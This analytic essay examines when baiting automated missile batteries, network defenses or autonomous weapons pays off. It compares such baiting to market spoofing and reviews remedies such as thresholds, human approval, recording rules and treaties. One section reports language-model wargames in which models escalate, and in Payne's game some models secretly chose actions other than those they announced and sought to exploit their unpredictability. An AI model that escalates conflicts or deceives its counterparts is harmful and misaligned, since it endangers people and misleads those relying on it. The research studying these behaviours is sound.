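A hostile actor has reason to provoke an automated defense only when it expects to gain more from the reaction than it stands to lose. A country may know exactly which radar track will make its rival's missile battery fire and still choose not to trigger it, because the missile might hit one of the country's own aircraft or the incident might start a war it does not want.

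### Three invented provocations

The following condition adds the risks of harm and discovery to the basic formula for baiting. It is a simplification for comparing cases and does not come from a military manual or a published study. Provoking a defense pays if

p(G − qL) − c − dD > 0.

Here p is the chance that the defense reacts, and G is the provoker's gain from the reaction. q is the chance that the reaction harms the provoker, and L is the size of that harm. c is the cost of the bait. d is the chance that somebody identifies the provoker, and D is the loss that would result. The provoker risks L only if the defense reacts, but it pays for the bait and risks being identified either way.

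The table applies the condition to three invented cases, all in the same arbitrary unit.

| Provoker | p | G | q | L | c | dD | Result |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Enemy in an open war | 0.8 | 10 | 0.05 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Rival in a crisis | 0.8 | 10 | 0.3 | 100 | 1 | 0 | −17 |
| Third party that bears no harm | 0.8 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 3 |

In an open war, the two sides are already shooting at each other, so provoking one more missile launch adds little danger, and the enemy has nothing to hide. The decoy is worth using if the battery reacts more than 11 percent of the time.

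In a crisis, the same decoy could start a war. Each reaction brings an expected harm of 30, three times the gain, so a decoy that is more likely to draw fire makes the result worse. If the battery were certain to fire, the result would fall from −17 to −21. The provocation would pay if the gain were above 31, which is possible if the provoker badly wants its rival to fire first and lose its claim to self-defense. It would also pay if the chance of harm were below about 9 percent. A government that wrongly put that chance at 5 percent would calculate a result of 3 and go ahead with a provocation that doesn't pay.

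The third party does well because the harm falls on the two countries that fight. Its own risk is discovery. The plan is no longer worthwhile if the chance of discovery is above 35 percent, or if the third party would lose more than 35 by being discovered, as it might if both victims turned on it.

Automatic retaliation increases q for the rival it would hit, but for a third party it increases only p. A country that automates its retaliation may therefore discourage its rival from provoking it while making a catalytic attack more attractive.

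Governments may have a reason to automate anyway. In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO to stay out. All three experiments produced at least some evidence that a nuclear threat was more credible or more effective if an automated system would carry it out, although the results were inconsistent. The respondents were reacting to a hypothetical threat, and none of them had to consider that someone else might trigger the system.

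The condition includes only the provoker's gains and losses, so if a baited weapon hits a school, the children's deaths count only if they help or hurt the provoker. It also treats each provocation in isolation, although a defender who recognizes the bait will probably be harder to provoke the next time.

### Where the comparison with spoofing fails

Each term in the condition has a counterpart in the order book:

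| Term | Spoofing | Provoking a defense |
|:---|:---|:---|
| p | Chance that rival programs change their orders | Chance that a battery fires or a network strikes back |
| G | A better price on the spoofer's real order | A wasted missile, an exposed radar or a political advantage |
| q and L | Chance and cost of a trade against the false orders | Chance and cost of retaliation or a wider war |
| c | Any fees for placing and cancelling orders | The price of a decoy or a forged signal |
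| d and D | Chance and cost of a ban, a fine or prison | Chance and cost of retaliation or lost allies |

The terms combine somewhat differently for a spoofer, because her orders can be filled even if no program reacts to them. Her expected loss therefore does not depend on p, and her condition is closer to pG − qL − c − dD > 0. She loses most when the trick fails and somebody trades with her, whereas a country that provokes its rival in a crisis may lose most if it succeeds in triggering the rival's defenses.

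The spoofer can also cancel her order, which ends her exposure within milliseconds, and she can limit her loss by displaying a smaller one. The CIA team off Cuba in 1962 could similarly switch off its false aircraft, but it could not have called back a missile or a fighter pilot's bomb. A $10,000 drone could set off a war, so the price of a decoy does not limit the damage either.

An exchange records every order, knows which firm placed it, and can fine or ban the trader responsible. A large enough fine can deter a spoofer. Michael Coscia spoofed many times, which gave investigators a pattern to measure. A government may need to provoke a battery only once, and no authority can fine it or force it to hand over its software. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can block them. The consequences of discovery for a government therefore depend mainly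 on what the victims are able and willing to do.

The law also treats the deception differently. Article 37 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions permits ruses of war, such as decoys, camouflage, mock operations and misinformation. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading the enemy to believe that the law of war protects someone and then betraying that trust, for example by pretending to surrender and then opening fire.

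Most baiting is a permitted ruse rather than perfidy, because it draws the enemy's fire instead of persuading him to hold it. An unarmed drone that looks armed on radar is a ruse. A bomber that poses as an airliner to get past an air-defense battery and then kills the battery's crew would be a clear candidate for perfidy.

Bait can be unlawful even when it is not perfidious. In Leys's scenario, the radar on the school invites an attack, so it does not fit the definition of perfidy. But the protocol separately requires each side, as far as feasible, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. The rule on ruses also does little to justify a third country tricking two others into a war, because the third country is not fighting either of them.

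Because ruses are permitted, a side in an open war can be discovered using them without consequence. Ukrainian commanders have even described their decoys to reporters.

### An extremist who provokes two countries

A third party may not need to hide. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) models an extremist who pushes two countries toward conflict even though everyone knows who he is and what he wants.

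The leaders of countries A and B each choose a hawkish or a dovish policy at the same time. Hawkish could mean sending troops to a border or starting a war. Each leader's payoff depends on both choices:

| Leader's own choice | Other leader is hawkish | Other leader is dovish |
|:---|:---:|:---:|
| Hawkish | −k | b − k |
| Dovish | −v | 0 |

k is the leader's cost of being hawkish, which only he knows. b is the advantage of being hawkish against a peaceful rival, and v is the loss from being peaceful when the rival is not. In the case that matters here, v is larger than b, so the more a leader expects aggression, the more reason he has to be aggressive himself. If he puts the chance that the other is hawkish at r, he chooses to be hawkish when

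k < b + (v − b)r.

Suppose that b is 2, v is 6, and each leader's k is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. Leaders with a k below 2 are always hawkish, and those above 6 are always dovish. The moderates in between do what they expect the other leader to do. If nobody provokes them, leaders are hawkish when their k is below 3.33, as it is for one in three.

Baliga and Sjöström then add an extremist who wants country A to be hawkish but would rather country B stayed peaceful. He knows how reluctant A's leader is to fight. All he can do is send a public message, and they suggest that Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000 may have been one. With these invented numbers, his provocation works as follows:

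1. Country A's leader has a k of 4, so he would stay dovish if left alone.
2. The extremist publicly provokes country B.
3. Country B's leader knows that the extremist does this only when it will make country A hawkish. He therefore becomes hawkish too, unless his k is above 6. The chance that he does so is 60 percent.
4. Country A's leader faces an r of 0.6 instead of 0.33. His limit rises to 2 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.4, so he becomes hawkish as everyone expected.

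The provocation has an effect because the extremist is selective. He stays quiet if A's leader is already hawkish or too peaceful to be moved, since a provocation would then only make country B more dangerous. His silence also does some damage, because country B can infer from it that A's leader is not one of the moderates whom a provocation would have moved, most of whom would have stayed dovish without one. Baliga and Sjöström show that the extremist leaves both leaders worse off, however hawkish or peaceful they are. Even the most hawkish leaders of country A, who want the same thing as the extremist, would be better off without him.

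The two leaders could in principle ignore the provocateur. Baliga and Sjöström quote David Fromkin's 1975 argument about terrorism: "You can always refuse to do what they want you to do". They answer that a leader who expects the other side to be hawkish loses by staying peaceful alone. The two leaders cannot easily agree to stay calm either, because each wants the other to stand down even if he himself plans to fight. A leader who does not respond may also look weak at home. Baliga and Sjöström think Jimmy Carter lost the 1980 presidential election partly because he handled the Iranian hostage crisis poorly. If looking weak hurts leaders enough, no stable outcome remains in which they ignore the provocation.

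The model has no automated weapons, but its formulas can show what they might change. Suppose country B has a system that always responds to a provocation with force, even if its leader would have preferred peace. The results with the same invented numbers are:

| | No extremist | Extremist | Extremist, and B responds automatically |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chance of a provocation | 0% | 10% | 24% |
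| Both countries hawkish | 11% | 18% | 38% |
| Both countries dovish | 44% | 36% | 24% |

The automatic response removes the 40 percent chance that country B's leader stays calm. Country A's leader knows this, so a provocation now makes him act aggressively even if his k is as high as 6. The extremist can therefore manipulate more leaders, and he provokes more than twice as often. The exact figures depend on the invented numbers, but the direction of the change follows from the assumption that leaders match the aggression they expect.

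The extremist has no such power if the other country's aggression makes a leader back down, as it does in the model when v is smaller than b. Provocation can also backfire on an extremist who does not know how his own leader will react. When tensions are low, country B may become hawkish while his own leader stays dovish. Provocation is more likely to succeed when tensions are already high.

Johnson's third party differs from this extremist because he wants both countries to fight. He would want to send the provocative message every time, so country B would learn nothing from it. Instead, he has to forge evidence of an attack or trigger a weapon directly, and then he does need to stay hidden.

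One of Baliga and Sjöström's real examples is the militant attack on the Indian Parliament in December 2001, when Pakistan had troops on its border with Afghanistan. They say Pakistan's intelligence agency, the ISI, supported the militants. India mobilized for war, and Pakistan moved the troops to the Indian border, which took pressure off the extremists. The sequence fits the model, although the two countries did not go to war, and it does not show that the militants knew how Pakistan's president would respond.

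### The rarity of preemptive war

A provoker who wants two countries to fight often has to make one of them believe that the other is about to attack. History suggests that this belief seldom starts a war. In his 1995 article *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth: Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen*, the political scientist Dan Reiter counted three preemptive wars, in which a country attacks because it expects to be attacked very soon, among all the wars between countries since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Counts that add preventive wars, in which a country fights because it fears a stronger rival later, are much higher, but a false warning of an imminent attack is meant to provoke a preemptive war.

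If leaders hold back even when they fear an attack, p is low for anyone who tries to frighten them into attacking first. With a p of 0.1 instead of 0.8, the third party's result falls from 3 to −4. Reiter's finding is therefore a good reason to doubt plans that depend on a government starting a war.

Reiter's count is weaker evidence about limited or deniable provocations, because it includes only wars. A provoker could benefit from a Harpy diving into a radar, a battery firing at a decoy or a program attacking a foreign hospital's computers without any of these adding to the count. The leaders Reiter studied also had to decide to attack, whereas an automatic weapon may fire before its owner has made any decision.

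If leaders usually stop the fighting after the first shot, someone who wants a war gains little from provoking that shot. A rival who wants only a small incident benefits from the same restraint, because it makes retaliation less likely. The historical record is therefore stronger evidence against catalytic war than against provocation in general. It also comes almost entirely from a time when people made these decisions, so it is a weak guide to how often automated defenses would be involved.

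### Wargames with automated weapons

Wargames could show how people behave when somebody tries to set off their weapons, but existing ones have mostly studied accidents. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American research organization RAND, describes a game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how autonomous their weapons were to signal resolve. This could help a provoker, because a player who visibly switches to a more automatic setting reveals that p has gone up.

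Another RAND study from the same year, *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, by Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, adapted a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. It aimed to see how the vehicles would perform in battles between companies of troops after a war has begun.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) has the design closest to a test of baiting. In it, 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, faced a fictional crisis set in 2026 near the Taiwan Strait, where many small Chinese militia boats confront an American aircraft carrier and its escorts. In the first move, each team set the rules for a new AI weapon. By the second move, the weapon had killed members of the militia, and each team had to respond to a China that either wanted to escalate or preferred to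 keep things as they were.

Crowding an automatic weapon with small boats would be an obvious way to bait it. But the deaths in the game are scripted and happen whatever rules the team has set, so the game cannot show which rules are easiest to exploit. No one plays a Chinese commander who has to weigh his crews' lives against the advantage of being shot at.

Lamparth and colleagues also had two language models simulate the teams. GPT-3.5 was more likely than GPT-4 to let the weapon fire automatically. When the researchers told it to prioritize the lives of American troops, then the ships, then avoiding escalation, it fired at the Chinese vessels more often. An instruction to protect one's own forces could therefore make such a model easier to provoke, although both models are now old.

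### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same language model play eight nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Two of the three scenarios began after one nation had invaded another or launched a cyberattack on it. All five models tested showed some form of escalation, and its timing was hard to predict.

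Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of this experiment with one small model and no initial attack. They scored every action, from −2 for peaceful steps to 60 for nuclear escalation. The average score per nation fell from 6.37 to 3.33 when they made the model's output less random, and to 2.76 when they asked the model to think about de-escalation before acting. Each setting had only ten runs, but the results suggest that a few words in a prompt can change how strongly a model reacts. A provoker who does not know the prompt's wording would therefore have trouble estimating p.

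In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games designed to allow deception. Each turn, they announced one action and could secretly choose another. The simulation occasionally replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the affected player knew this was an accident. Some models then tried to benefit from this. GPT-5.2, for example, reasoned that its opponent might now think it unpredictable.

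In a game between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4, one copy wrote that its unpredictable reputation would keep the other guessing, "potentially causing them to overreact". This is the closest any of these players comes to baiting, but it would have depended on the opponent's judgment, because the opponent had no fixed rule to trigger.

Payne's results also suggest that provoking such a model could be easy but unrewarding. The opponent backed down after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear threats or attacks, and no model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. In the condition above, p and q would both be high, the pattern that makes provocation in a crisis so damaging.

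It is unclear how much of this aggression comes from the models themselves. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries. The models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when that side had the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in more than one way (for example, players could invent their own moves), and they stress that they do not know which difference mattered. A simulated provoker might be just as sensitive to its instructions and bait its rival only if its goal made baiting worthwhile.

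None of these wargames and simulations tests baiting directly. A direct test would give one player a defense with a fixed response rule and another player something to gain from setting it off. A third player could try to set it off in secret and be penalized if the others found out. Researchers could then vary q, L and d, and run each game with and without the provoker, as Wang and colleagues did with their spoofer. At least some runs would need human players, because the condition assumes that a provoker can estimate the risk of war, and people in a crisis may be bad at that.

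## Making automated reactions harder to exploit

The best evidence on remedies comes from simulated markets, where researchers can also measure what each remedy costs honest traders.

### Hiding the best prices

A spoofer usually places her false order just behind the best price, where it has the most influence. Wang and colleagues propose that the exchange hide the innermost price levels on both sides of the order book. Traders could still place orders at the hidden prices, and the exchange would report every trade immediately.

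In an invented example, buyers are bidding 101, 99 and 98. A spoofer would place a false bid for 200 units at 100, which makes every bid up to 100 look hopeless to a belief learner. If the exchange hides the best bid, the spoofer sees 99 as the highest bid and places her false bid at 98, where it affects only prices that few buyers were considering. She also takes a greater risk, because she can't see how many real orders would trade before hers.

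Wang and colleagues tested the idea with 64 ordinary traders and one who could choose whether to spoof. The table shows the ordinary traders' total surplus (the midpoint of each reported confidence interval) and how often the other trader spoofed. A range means the search found several equilibria.

| Shocks | Reading errors | Nothing hidden | One level hidden | Two hidden | Four hidden |
|:---|:---|:---|:---|:---|:---|
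| Small | Large | 41,793 (100%) | 41,948 (0%) | 41,894 (0%) | 41,664–41,672 (0–8%) |
| Medium | Medium | 41,753–41,777 (100%) | 41,890–42,033 (0–71%) | 41,823 (90%) | 38,917–41,769 (0–62%) |
| Large | Small | 41,710 (100%) | 41,192–41,593 (0–100%) | 41,211 (100%) | about 39,680 (0%) |

In the first market, hiding one level ends the spoofing and raises surplus by about 155, or 0.4 percent. The gain is small because spoofing lowers surplus by about 430, while hiding one level would itself lower it by 280 to 350 if nobody could spoof. In the market with large shocks, spoofing costs the ordinary traders little, and hidden orders are often out of date by the time they become visible. Hiding prices therefore does more harm than good there, and with four levels hidden, nobody learns from the order book.

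A spoofer can try to uncover the hidden prices. In the example above, she could probe by bidding for one unit at 102, so that her own bid is hidden and the bid at 101 appears. She could then place her 200 units at 100 and withdraw the probe. But if a seller is waiting at 102, the probe trades. Wang and colleagues found that a spoofer had to probe several times per step to earn more than she would without probing. More probes led to more unwanted trades and did not reliably increase profit. They conclude that spoofers can't easily get around the hidden levels. But they designed the probing strategies themselves, and a learning algorithm might find a better one.

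An exchange could instead charge traders for cancelling orders, but honest traders would pay too. Critics whom Wang and colleagues cite argue that such a fee would discourage dealers from posting honest quotes and could slow the market's recovery after a crash.

### Ignoring the orders that are easiest to fake

Traders can also protect themselves by changing how they learn. In one altered rule, a belief learner leaves one price level out of its calculations. It loses the most information by ignoring the best bid and ask, but does almost as well as before if it ignores the second or third level. Since the spoofer places its false bid one tick behind the best bid, ignoring the second level usually removes the false bid.

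The other altered rule uses all the orders but adjusts the price it calculates from them. In one version, a buyer bids up to 10 ticks more than the calculated price, and a seller asks up to 10 ticks less. More orders then trade quickly, and the prices of those real trades give everyone better information.

The table shows the ordinary traders' surplus in the market with small shocks and large reading errors, when they all use the same rule and remember only the last two trades.

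| Rule | No spoofer | Spoofer |
|:---|---:|---:|
| Standard belief learning | 41,656 | 41,347 |
| Ignore the second price level | 41,737 | 41,737 |
| Adjust the price by up to 10 ticks | 42,595 | 42,560 |
| Both changes | 42,599 | 42,598 |

Both changes improve results even without a spoofer, so traders give up nothing for the protection here. The price adjustment protects them less when conditions are less stable. In the market with large shocks, traders who could adjust their prices but not ignore a level still lost at least 360 to the spoofer.

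The spoofer in these tests did not move its false bid after traders changed their rules. It could move the bid to a price level that traders still count, although in a separate test its profit fell when it moved the bid further from the best price. The search also found equilibria in which all traders keep the standard rule and lose to the spoofer as before, so traders may not switch rules even when a better one is available.

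Air defense designers could likewise give less weight to features that are cheap to fake. A foam drone with a Luneburg lens can look like an armed drone on radar, so a radar echo alone is weak evidence of an armed drone. If the designers also require a matching heat signature, for example, the attacker has to build a more expensive decoy. But the defense could then miss real attacks that lack or hide the extra feature, so the risk to the defender depends on how common those attacks are.

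### Clearing the market at intervals

Most exchanges match orders continuously, but a frequent call market collects orders for a short interval and then matches them all at once. *The Spoofing Resistance of Frequent Call Markets* (Liu, Polukarov and colleagues, 2022) simulates both kinds of market with the same types of trader. The spoofer again bids for 200 units one tick below the best bid. The table gives the average surplus per trader in a market with 200 traders and an unstable underlying value.

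| Market | Ordinary trader, no spoofer | Ordinary trader, spoofer | Spoofer | False units traded |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Continuous | 6,420 | 6,049 | 6,664 | 3 |
| Cleared every 10 steps | 6,417 | 6,739 | −20,796 | 1,457 |

In the continuous market, the spoofer sees each change in the best bid and moves its false bid to avoid a trade. In the call market, it gets no new prices until the interval ends, so other traders sell to it before it can react. When Liu and colleagues slowed the spoofer in a continuous market, it lost money too. When 200 traders could choose their strategies, each trader's chance of spoofing in equilibrium was 18 to 29 percent in continuous markets and zero in call markets.

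The benefit to honest traders is less certain than the loss to the spoofer. According to the table, honest traders gain when the spoofer enters the call market. But the study also reports that the market's efficiency, the share of possible gains from trade that traders achieve, falls from 0.77 to 0.60. These results are hard to reconcile. Call markets also make everyone wait, which matters to a trader who needs to sell immediately.

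A missile battery can't wait for the end of an interval if a missile will arrive in 20 seconds, but a program that defends a computer network could block suspicious traffic at once and hold any counterattack for a day. Its owner would then have time to find out who sent the traffic. This delay would work differently from the one in a call market, because the provoker has no false order that somebody could trade against. Real attackers would also be punished later.

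### Raising the threshold

The most obvious way to stop a battery from firing at the wrong things is to require stronger evidence before it fires. In a hypothetical example, a battery detects 100 ambiguous tracks, 5 of them attacks and 95 harmless. At a loose setting, it fires at 95 percent of attacks and 10 percent of harmless tracks. At a strict setting, it fires at 80 percent of attacks and 2 percent of harmless tracks. An opponent then adds 20 baits that look just like attacks.

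| Setting | Shots at the 5 attacks | Shots at the 95 harmless tracks | Shots at the 20 baits |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Loose | 4.75 | 9.5 | 19 |
| Strict | 4 | 1.9 | 16 |

The strict setting prevents 80 percent of the shots at harmless tracks but only 16 percent of the shots at baits. It also lets through an average of one attack per raid, up from one every four raids. A higher threshold filters out harmless tracks much better than baits because harmless tracks resemble attacks only by chance, while the opponent designed the baits to resemble them. After the change, baits account for 89 percent of the wasted shots, up from 67 percent.

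The strict setting also does little to discourage the opponent. In the earlier example of an open war, a decoy was worth using if the battery reacted to it more than 11 percent of the time. If the decoy perfectly copies a real attack, a battery strict enough to make it not worth using would also ignore at least 89 percent of real attacks. The strict setting is more useful against crude decoys, and in peacetime, when shooting at an airliner may be worse than missing a drone.

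### Responding at random

A defense could also fire at only some of the tracks that meet its threshold, chosen at random. Random selection alone doesn't help it tell baits from attacks. If the battery in the example takes only half of its shots, the loose setting produces 9.5 shots at baits instead of 19, but only about 2.4 shots at the 5 real attacks.

Randomness makes the rule harder to learn. The Norwegian day traders needed only a few trades to see how Timber Hill's program behaved, because it did the same thing every time. If a battery reacts to a certain signal only half the time, an opponent who tests the signal once and sees no reaction has learned little. Even in five tests, there is about a 3 percent chance that a signal that works will draw no reaction.

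Random timing may have fewer drawbacks than random inaction. Liu and colleagues also varied the interval in their call market between 0 and 20 steps, so nobody knew when it would end. The spoofer's average loss grew by 7 percent in the market shown above and by 5 percent in a market with a more stable value. The change did not reduce efficiency. A defense might similarly switch a radar on at irregular times, so that a spy plane's operators can't tell whether the radar reacted to the plane or would have come on anyway.

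Wang and colleagues decided against hiding a random number of price levels because traders would have trouble checking that the exchange was following its own rules. Armed forces would have a similar problem with a battery that fires at random. Its commanders could not predict how it would respond to a particular track, and investigators would find it hard to tell a malfunction from an unlucky draw.

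Randomness suits automatic retaliation better than missile defense, because a counterattack that is only probable can still deter an enemy. In the earlier example of a third party that suffers no harm, cutting the chance of a reaction from 80 to 40 percent turned the third party's expected gain of 3 into an expected loss of 1. But a country that randomizes whether it retaliates will still sometimes attack an innocent one.

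### Asking a person first

A person who must approve each shot can notice that a signal makes no sense, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. But the approval means little if it depends on the machine's judgment. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, which can lead people to follow the system even when other information contradicts it.

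The crews of the Patriot batteries that shot down allied jets in Iraq in 2003 could have overridden the system but "deferred to the machine's analysis", according to Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots*. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* blames the design of the job as well as the crews. The Army had automated whatever it could and left the operators to watch for mistakes, which research and experience show people do poorly.

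John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the Army's internal efforts to make Patriot crews more vigilant after the shootdowns. His report for the think tank CNAS (Hawley, 2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on such systems. Breaking Defense (2017) quotes his conclusion that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". This implies that the crew's training matters more than whether the manual describes a human in the loop.

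Even a well-trained operator's decisions depend on what she can see. Suppose the battery in the threshold example uses its loose setting and an operator must approve each shot. If she sees only the radar picture that fooled the software and approves 95 percent of the shots, the number fired at baits falls from 19 to 18. If a separate camera lets her recognize three out of four baits, the number falls to about five. If the camera also leads her to reject shots at one in ten real attacks, the battery shoots at 4.3 of the 5 attacks instead of 4.75. Most of the improvement comes from the camera, which software could also use.

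The operator also needs time. If a battery detects a target 20 kilometers away and its interceptor needs 15 seconds to get there, the operator has 65 seconds to decide whether to fire at a drone flying at 250 meters a second, but only 5 seconds for a missile flying at 1,000 meters a second.

If crews check slow targets but let the software handle fast ones, a provoker will imitate a fast one. That requires an expensive decoy with a powerful engine, or electronic equipment like the CIA's Palladium.

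### Waiting for the first blow

Leys proposes four rules for autonomous weapons in a crisis. The most demanding is that a swarm may not shoot first unless it has to protect human life. A swarm is a group of networked drones that can keep working after losing some members, such as the hundred or so small Perdix drones that the US military has released from a fighter jet.

He imagines a swarm patrolling a disputed border. A missile battery's radar locks on, and the swarm calculates that a missile would destroy 5 to 10 percent of its drones. The drones are allowed to dodge, but not to fire at the missile or its launcher until the missile has exploded. A human pilot could hardly accept that rule, but a swarm would lose only a small share of its drones, and there would be no soldier's death to push the government toward war.

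This rule defeats a provoker who relies on a false signal, since a radar that only imitates missile guidance will never cause an explosion. He would have to make a real attack, which takes more resources and leaves more evidence, and he would lose much of his claim to be the victim. According to Leys, waiting also lets the owner prove that an attack took place, lets the swarm match its response to the actual damage, and gives people more time to intervene.

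The exception for human life is necessary, but a provoker can exploit it by faking a threat to people. A false track headed for a town would still draw fire. Most of the defenses in the earlier examples protect ships, cities or soldiers, so they would fall under the exception. The rule also lets a real enemy take the first shot without immediate danger to itself, and the damage could be much greater than 10 percent. The rule works best for expendable drones on patrol, though a country could also choose not to send them.

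Two other rules deal with weapons that have lost contact with their commanders. The first is a "*jus ad bellum* switch", named after the law on when countries may go to war, which sets whether a weapon operates under wartime or peacetime rules. In Leys's example, an enemy has destroyed a country's satellites, but the country can still reach its unmanned submarines by very low frequency radio. This link carries too little data to steer the submarines, but enough to signal that the war has ended. After receiving that signal, a submarine that meets an enemy destroyer may fire only if the ship poses an immediate threat.

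If that link fails too, an "auto-off" rule applies. After perhaps 72 hours without confirmation that the war continues, the submarine returns to a defensive setting and stops hunting for targets.

Both rules make weapons harder to bait outside a war, because fewer signals will make them fire. But anyone who forged the message that a war had begun would make a whole fleet easier to provoke. Leys acknowledges that enemies may hack the switch, but thinks a military that can't protect basic communications would probably lose the war anyway. That answer is less convincing in a crisis, when a third party may need only one forged message to start the war. With auto-off, an enemy can make weapons passive by jamming their communications for three days. Leys accepts this risk because holding fire breaks no law and makes escalation less likely.

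### Recording why the weapon fired

Leys's fourth rule is that an autonomous weapon must save and transmit the data behind its decision before it fires. He calls it the "Orange Box" rule, after the color of aircraft flight recorders. This is the rule that could help Israel prove there was a radar on the school.

The rule makes a repeat less likely, although it does not stop the first shot. Engineers can study the signal that fooled the weapon and update other weapons before an opponent uses the same trick again. Nearby weapons can compare a hacked drone's reports with what they observe. The record may also help the owner prove that somebody else had taken control. Leys assumes only that investigators would find the data useful, not that they could fully explain the software's decision.

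A good record could also deter a hidden third party, whose plan in the earlier example was no longer worthwhile once the chance of discovery passed 35 percent. But this works only if the other victim believes the record, and a government that has just lost a school full of children may assume its rival faked the data. The two sides could make that less likely by agreeing beforehand on how to store and verify such records.

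Transmitting the data may reveal the weapon's position, and an enemy may jam the signal. If the weapon holds its fire whenever it can't send the data, jamming disables it. If it fires anyway, a provoker can jam the signal before baiting the weapon, and no copy of the data will remain once the weapon has destroyed itself.

### Agreements between states

A country can adopt most of these rules without anyone's permission. Leys counts on this, since he expects governments to follow his rules out of self-interest rather than fear of punishment. Agreements need the cooperation of the other side, which may be the provoker.

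CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) examines confidence-building measures, steps such as notification, monitoring and shared rules that lower the risk of an unintended war. It bases them on all countries' shared interest in preventing such a war. A rival that wants a battery to fire first may share that interest, because it wants an incident but not a war. A third party that wants two countries to fight does not share it.

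The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 shows that rivals can sometimes agree to give up provocation. The two navies had been harassing each other for years. The agreement banned simulated attacks, such as aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The United States proposed the talks in 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Both governments evidently decided the harassment was not worth the danger. A similar ban could cover locking a radar onto an autonomous weapon, which would turn an ambiguous act into a clear violation.

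Such agreements have limits even between governments that want to avoid war. Soviet and American ships still bumped each other in the Black Sea in 1988, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Air and naval incidents between the United States and China continued after agreements in 1998 and 2014, according to CNAS. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* says China can also act through fishing boats and law enforcement vessels, which a US–China version of the 1972 agreement would not cover. A provoker could use the same gap by sending a fishing boat to set off an automatic weapon.

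CNAS suggests a comparable agreement for autonomous systems. Other countries can't inspect a drone's software, but they can see whether it keeps its distance or shoots. A country might also announce that its autonomous ships will fire back if fired on. If every country followed that rule and no country's weapons shot first, the situation could be stable. But a third party could exploit the announcement by firing at one country's ship from a place where another country will get the blame.

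Markings that show how autonomous a weapon is have the same weakness, since the markings that help a careful rival avoid the weapon also help a hostile one find it and provoke it. CNAS warns that markings are useful only if countries have strong reasons to use them honestly. Keeping autonomous weapons out of certain areas avoids this problem because it leaves a provoker nothing to bait there. But the most dangerous areas are often claimed by two countries, and neither may want to withdraw if that would look like giving up its claim.

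Agreements are most promising when the two countries that a third party wants to set against each other can talk before either one attacks. The US–Russian agreement on dangerous military activities contains a procedure that could help. A side that detects harmful interference with its command networks may notify the other, according to the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016). If the other side finds that its own activities are the cause, it must quickly end the interference. If it finds that they are not, both have reason to look for an outsider. A counterattack launched automatically within seconds would leave no time for these steps.
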